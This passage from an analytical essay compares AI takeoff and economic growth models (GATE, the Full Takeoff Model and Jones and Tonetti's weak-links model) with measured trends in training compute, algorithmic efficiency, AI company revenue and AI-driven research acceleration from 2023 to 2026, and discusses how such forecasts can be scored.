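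The three obstacles changed the shape of the run as well as its speed. Explosive growth moved from past the halfway point of the transition to the very end, so people would spend most of the transition in a booming but recognisable economy. A government that waited for 30% growth before acting would have much less of the transition left. The run still ended the same way, so adding new mechanisms does not necessarily change the outcome. None of the obstacles stops chips and algorithms from adding workers without limit, which is what makes growth explosive in GATE.

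Epoch AI concluded that explosive growth is plausible in more circumstances than it had expected, though not certain. It also worried that adding obstacles until the results looked reasonable would amount to choosing the answer in advance. The initial investment remained a weak point because the first two obstacles together reduced it only from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was investing.

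A resource that AI cannot produce more of might change the outcome. GATE has a setting for a fixed resource such as land, which could hold back growth even late in the transition, according to Epoch AI's technical paper. The three-obstacle experiment did not test this resource separately.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, called it an impressive achievement and recommended publication. His main criticism concerns ρ, which sets how strongly tasks hold one another back. GATE keeps ρ constant during a run, but the relationship between people and AI may change as AI improves. For example, an AI that does routine work makes an experienced professional more valuable, while a later version might supervise or replace that professional. Golub thought that many of GATE's qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changed over time or varied across the economy. A preset can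 set ρ higher or lower, but it cannot make ρ change during a run.

Golub also questioned the assumption behind Epoch AI's research obstacle, that developers invest too little because others share the benefits of their work. He argued that developers also don't bear all the harm from dangers such as loss of control of weapons, biological hazards and political instability, so society might be better off with less investment. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to GATE to study this, and discussing the new tasks that people might take up as AI automates the old ones.

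### A growth model with stronger bottlenecks

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model in which output depends heavily on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links. The key parameter is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is another way of expressing ρ:

σ = 1 / (1 − ρ).

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Davidson's best guess for ρ corresponds to 0.67 and GATE's default to 0.61. To see how much this matters, suppose AI becomes infinitely good at tasks that account for a third of the economy, roughly the share that goes to paying people for cognitive work. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

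(1 / (1 − 1/3))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The economy grows by less than a fifth with Jones and Tonetti's value, grows by 87% with GATE's, and more than doubles with Davidson's.

This difference comes partly from a parameter value. Jones and Tonetti's σ corresponds to a ρ of about −2.3, which is within the range of −5 to −0.2 that Epoch AI gives for GATE, so a conservative GATE preset could use it. But Epoch AI found that much stricter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration in GATE, so other parts of the two models must account for much of the disagreement.

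One of these is investment. GATE's planner can invest a large share of world output in AI because it foresees the returns. In Jones and Tonetti's model, investment and research each receive a fixed share of output, so an investment boom cannot occur. Their model also has no training runs. Machines improve as ideas accumulate, and firms automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

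Jones and Tonetti ran the model with two rates at which machines improve relative to people. The first is 3.6% a year, as in American private business since 1950. The second is 9.5%, which assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. For each rate, they tried three assumptions about how far automation goes: a few tasks always need people, the share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or AI and other machines eventually do everything.

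The middle ending has a threshold much like the one for *r*. Jones and Tonetti combine the returns to research and the effect of automation into one number, Φ. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and settles at a finite rate if Φ is below 1 and the population supplying the labour grows at a steady rate. Φ is 0.95 with the private-business rate and 2.06 with the computer-industry rate. The two cases use the same equations and differ mainly in how much new ideas improve machines.

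Even explosive growth takes decades to arrive in this model. With the computer-industry rate, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. With the private-business rate, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and the three endings are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, although one leads to explosive growth and another to stagnation. Two runs can therefore follow the same course over any period that matters to a planner and still diverge later.

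Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They call this step "heroic" and their numbers preliminary. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that little in their model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. If AI automates tasks in a way that earlier machines did not, historical rates are a poor guide. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since damage to a single link can do great harm. Slow economic growth would then be no reason to expect the dangers to arrive slowly too.

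### Values, equations and shared inputs

Some of the differences among these futures come from values that a preset could change, and others from equations that it cannot:

| Difference between futures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Software progress accelerates or slows after AI takes over research | The value of *r*, if the equations let AI research feed directly into more AI research |
| An acceleration continues or soon levels off | The value of the ceiling on software, in models that have one |
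| Automating a third of the economy has a small or large effect | The value of ρ or σ |
| Some tasks always need people | A value in Jones and Tonetti's model, but fixed by the equations in GATE and the Full Takeoff Model |
| Investors anticipate automation, respond to it or do neither | The equations |
| Each round of improvement has a minimum length | The equations |
| People and AI change from partners into rivals | The equations, because ρ is constant |

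Changing a model's settings can alter the course of events only if the model has a built-in threshold and the presets lie on both sides of it. None of these models has a branch for political intervention or loss of control of AI, so no preset can produce either.

Running several models on shared inputs would show how much of the variety in results comes from the models and how much from their inputs. Climate researchers did this when six teams modelled the same five storylines. For AI, the modellers would first have to agree on what counts as full automation, which tasks it includes, and how much AI can already do. They could then choose low, middle and high values for quantities that can be measured independently of any one model, such as growth in chips, research staff and algorithmic efficiency. An AGI training requirement would not work as a shared input, because Jones and Tonetti's model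 has no equivalent parameter.

Each team would run its own model with all three sets of values and publish the full curves. If each model's three curves had similar shapes after rescaling time, but different models gave differently shaped curves from the same inputs, the presets would mainly change the speed of events, and their course would depend on the choice of model. If the models agreed with one another and the curves changed shape between the low and high values, the presets would cover more of the uncertainty than their critics think. A mixed result is more likely, with large changes of shape near thresholds and mostly changes of speed elsewhere.

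Better measurements would help locate the thresholds. In Tadepalli's analysis, knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets, to see how much progress they can make with less compute. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. With those figures, modellers could check whether the compute bottleneck cuts the returns by a factor of three, which would put all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates below 1.

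## How the presets compare with events from 2023 to 2026

By December 2026, several of the presets' assumptions could be compared with measurements, and the first of the 2025 update's dated milestones had come due.

### Training compute and algorithms

With the best-guess settings of 2023, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Most of this comes from spending, which grows by a factor of 1.9 because world output rises by 3% a year, the share of output spent on computing by 19%, and the share of computing used for training by 55%. Better algorithms add a factor of about 1.25, and cheaper hardware adds a little more. The 2025 update used about twelvefold growth a year, including fourfold growth in physical compute.

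Physical compute seems to have grown much more slowly than that. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some more capable than anything before them, took less than 1e26 FLOP to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and added that public estimates had typically been too high. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took roughly 3e25 FLOP. Growing from there to 1e26 by late 2026 works out to about 1.4-fold a year. In the update's central scenario, training runs reach about 1e27 FLOP by 2026. Even in its "AI winter" scenario, they grow a thousandfold between GPT-4 and 2035, or about 1.8-fold a year.

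This comparison is rough because it compares models from different companies, and some developers have trained larger ones. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. They stressed that they were extremely uncertain about this. They were checking *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario they had published with others in April 2025, and found that other measures of compute had grown about as fast as they had predicted.

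Companies were buying computing power quickly but using much of it for things other than one huge training run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, equal to about 6% of the roughly $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024. The forecaster behind the 2025 update had imagined a single run taking closer to half of a company's compute budget. In the Full Takeoff Model, the largest run also uses a rapidly growing share of the world's chips.

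Most of the evidence suggests that algorithms improved faster than either set of forecasts assumed. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic improvements had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, twice the rate in the update's aggressive scenario.

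Patel and Han (2026) give a much lower estimate in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year.

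Their experiments covered only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and used at most 1e19 FLOP. Some algorithms help far more in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor at 1e20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 1e25. Experiments with small models would miss nearly all of that gain. Sixfold is therefore probably the better guide to the most advanced models, though the true figure could be well below it.

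| Growth per year | 2023 best guess | Update, conservative | Update, central | Update, aggressive | Estimates for the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | about 2× | 4×, falling to 1.5× | 4×, falling to 2.5× | about 4× | about 1.4× or less, from GPT-4 to most Claude models of 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 1.25× | 1.5× | 3×, falling to 2.25× | 3× | about 6× (Ho and colleagues), 1.9× in small models (Patel and Han) |
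| Effective compute | about 2.5× | 6×, falling to 2.25× | 12×, falling to about 5.6× | 12× | about 8× with the higher estimate for algorithms, 2.7× with the lower |

The largest training runs grew no faster than in the conservative scenario, while algorithms probably improved faster than in the aggressive one. No named preset has this combination. With the higher estimate for algorithms, total growth was not far from the update's twelvefold, but only because the update's errors on run size and algorithms partly cancelled out. A government that used the size of training runs as its warning sign could have mistaken 2026 for the start of an AI winter.

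The Full Takeoff Model has no term for training data, but Patel and Han found that about two thirds of the efficiency gain they measured, in orders of magnitude, came from data. If developers ran out of ways to improve their data, much of what counts as software progress in the model could stop, however many researchers they hired. Patel and Han say they have no particular reason to expect this, and that AI researchers might be good at testing new data.

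### A rate of progress that kept changing

In all three of the update's scenarios, algorithmic efficiency improves at a steady or falling rate until AI takes over most of the research. Progress in measured capabilities has instead sped up. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index estimates test difficulty and model ability together, which puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

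A second acceleration came in 2026. OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The second line covers less than a year of releases from one company, so the exact ratio could easily change.

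Pretraining loss also misses much of the progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The Full Takeoff Model can count this only as better software, although reinforcement learning has its own costs and may reach its own limits. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught". It changed its website to show the Epoch Capabilities Index by default instead of effective compute.

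Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, as degrees of temperature are. Ten points at the top of the index may therefore represent more or less improvement than ten points at the bottom. Whether progress appears to have doubled in speed depends partly on the scale, so it is hard to score a preset by the shape of its capability curve. Dated milestones avoid some of this problem because they describe what AI can do.

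### The dated milestones

| Milestone | Scenario | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats researchers on nearly all tests from 2024 or earlier by the end of 2025 | Aggressive | Probably late |
| AI companies' revenue grows about tenfold in 2025 | Aggressive | Missed, at 4.7-fold |
| AI can automate all tasks by the end of 2026 | Aggressive | Missed |
| Revenue grows three- to tenfold in 2025 | Central | Met |
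| AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 | Central | Probably met |
| AI noticeably speeds up AI research only in the early 2030s | Conservative | Already wrong |

On SWE-bench Verified, a 2024 test in which AI fixes real software problems, the best score at the end of 2025 was 81%, which is high but well short of saturation. Forecasters in a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite had expected 88%. Lorica notes that many benchmarks had become obsolete by December 2026. The aggressive scenario's author also expected papers in mathematics and computer science for which AI had done most of the research to appear soon after the end of 2025. They appeared during 2026, roughly on time.

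In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Anthropic's growth alone would have suggested that the aggressive scenario was coming true.

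Full automation did not happen by the aggressive preset's date. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who expect very fast progress, still thought AI that can replace all human researchers was yet to come. But if full automation arrives only one or two years late, the aggressive preset will have been far closer than the conservative one, which puts it in 2035–36.

In the central scenario, most of society realizes in 2026 what is coming. This prediction is harder to score. The AI Futures Project made a similar one in *AI 2027*, measured by a public survey. In August 2026 they called it their biggest error because the survey had shown no increase in concern, but they thought people were paying much more attention to AI than a year earlier and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

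### What AI could automate and what it has automated

The 20% milestone concerns what AI could readily automate, which nobody measures directly. The best evidence is AI's actual effect on research at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on compute, staffing and unreleased models.

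METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Its main estimate, from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

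If AI accounts for four fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9, its contribution alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The Full Takeoff Model can be used to convert this into a rough share of research tasks automated. With the playground's parallelisation penalty of 0.7, that speedup takes about 2.1 times as much research effort, since 2.1^0.7 ≈ 1.7. Under Davidson's two formulas for the effect of automation, AI would have to take over between 22% and 53% of research tasks to produce that much extra effort. If the total acceleration were only 1.3 rather than 1.9, the range would be 10% to 26%.

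The 20% milestone was therefore probably met, though METR's low estimate leaves it in doubt. Thomas Kwa's guess that AI could already automate 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 also supports this, as does the 2023 forecaster's run, in which the share reaches 32% in 2026. The formulas assume that AI takes over whole tasks, but in practice it also helps people with tasks they still do, which could produce the same acceleration with fewer tasks automated.

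The central scenario was about right on the share but too low on its effect on the pace of AI progress. In that scenario, the overall pace barely increases in 2026 and 2027 and takes off only in 2028, when AI can do more than 80% of research. If METR is right, the feedback loop that the update's spreadsheets left out was already making a large difference at one company by October 2026.

Other measures of AI's contribution vary widely. The AI Futures Project found that the estimated coding speed-up in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25-fold with a model from September 2025 to fourfold with one from April 2026. An earlier METR study of programmers measured a speed-up of only 1.04- to 1.2-fold, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Faster coding does not speed up research by the same amount. Kwa considers the case in which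 non-coding work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on such work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

Anthropic's redactions limit what outsiders can check, because METR could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Much of the evidence also concerned tasks with clear answers, as Lorica notes, and progress may be slower on open-ended research. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

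None of this evidence measures automation in the wider economy. AI can transform work at the company that builds it, where the staff know it best and can use unreleased models, years before it transforms a hospital or a building site. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, whereas extending the recent average gives about 3%. The year has not begun, so it is too early to score either figure, but 23% growth would require a one-year acceleration far beyond anything in the historical record.

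### How the AI Futures authors changed their forecasts

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time toward earlier dates. At the start of the year, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder was early 2032. In April he moved it to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2028. The AI Futures Project attributed the change mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut his estimate of the task length required for an Automated Coder from three years to one.

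The August update used new methods based on coding uplift and revenue, but moved the dates only slightly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had judged that events were moving at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and the August update raised that estimate to 70% to 90%. AI's speed-up of software research was well behind most of the other measures, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start.

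METR's assessment reversed that judgement in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. All the forecasters now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had given a 50% chance of such an AI before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028.

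This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even their most aggressive probability distribution had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold that year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, partly because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier.

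Lifland and colleagues responded by discarding every simulation that did not match the new estimate. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the dates became later, because many of the other runs took less than six months to go from 1.2 to 1.7. They compared the results with several simple extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This filtering requires thousands of runs, because a set of three presets might include none that match, and a new one would then have to be added.

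If the new forecasts are right, the AGI training requirement, the most influential parameter in Davidson's model, is much lower than Davidson's best guess of 1e36 FLOP. If effective compute grows eight- to twelvefold a year from GPT-4's 3e25 FLOP and AI can do all cognitive work by the end of 2027, the requirement would be roughly 6e29 to 5e30 FLOP. That is five to six orders of magnitude below the best guess and fairly close to the 3e29 that the 2023 forecaster entered in the playground. The date would also be earlier than 2029, the 10th percentile in Davidson's standard Monte Carlo analysis.

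### How much one history can reveal

Each year produces only one outcome, which is weak evidence of whether a forecast range was too narrow. If ranges are meant to contain the truth 80% of the time, a well-calibrated forecaster misses with one in five, while an overconfident one might miss with half. The overconfident forecaster is then only 2.5 times as likely to miss with any single range, but about nine times as likely to miss with exactly five out of ten independent ranges. The parameters of takeoff and growth models are not independent, however. One technical advance, such as the reasoning models of 2024, can raise algorithmic efficiency, task length and revenue together, so ten misses may reflect only two or three separate surprises.

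A probability distribution makes it possible to measure how badly a forecast missed. The AI Futures Project's distribution gave the observed acceleration less than a 4% chance. If a rival model had given it a 40% chance, the observation would favour the rival by a factor of more than ten. Nobody can do this calculation for the 2025 update because its aggressive and conservative scenarios have no probabilities.

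Scoring also depends on what the authors meant to predict. *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so they mostly kept the original dates. Missed dates in the story therefore only partly reflect errors in the team's own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo's February grade of 65% also depended on averaging over categories, since averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

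More data may not narrow the range. An AI Futures Project author told a reader that evidence from 2026 should, on average, reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder will arrive, but that a year of slow progress could increase it by spreading the remaining probability over many later years.

A better test would separate errors in the inputs from errors in the equations. One could enter the measured growth in compute, algorithms and investment since 2023 into the Full Takeoff Model and check whether it reproduces how much AI sped up research in 2026. If it does, the presets' errors came mainly from their input values. Otherwise the equations are wrong, and any preset that forecast events correctly would have done so by accident. The 2025 update did part of this test by entering twelvefold growth, but did not compare the run with later events.

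Epoch AI's April 2026 study used another method that could test presets. It fitted several curves to earlier data and compared how well each predicted later data that had been left out of the fit. A model with dozens of parameters should do better than a straight line in such a test before anyone relies on its forecast for the next ten years.

Both tests need data that companies mostly keep private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Davidson wants companies to publish how they measure algorithmic progress at different scales. Benchmarks are becoming a less useful substitute for this data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn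 that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure.
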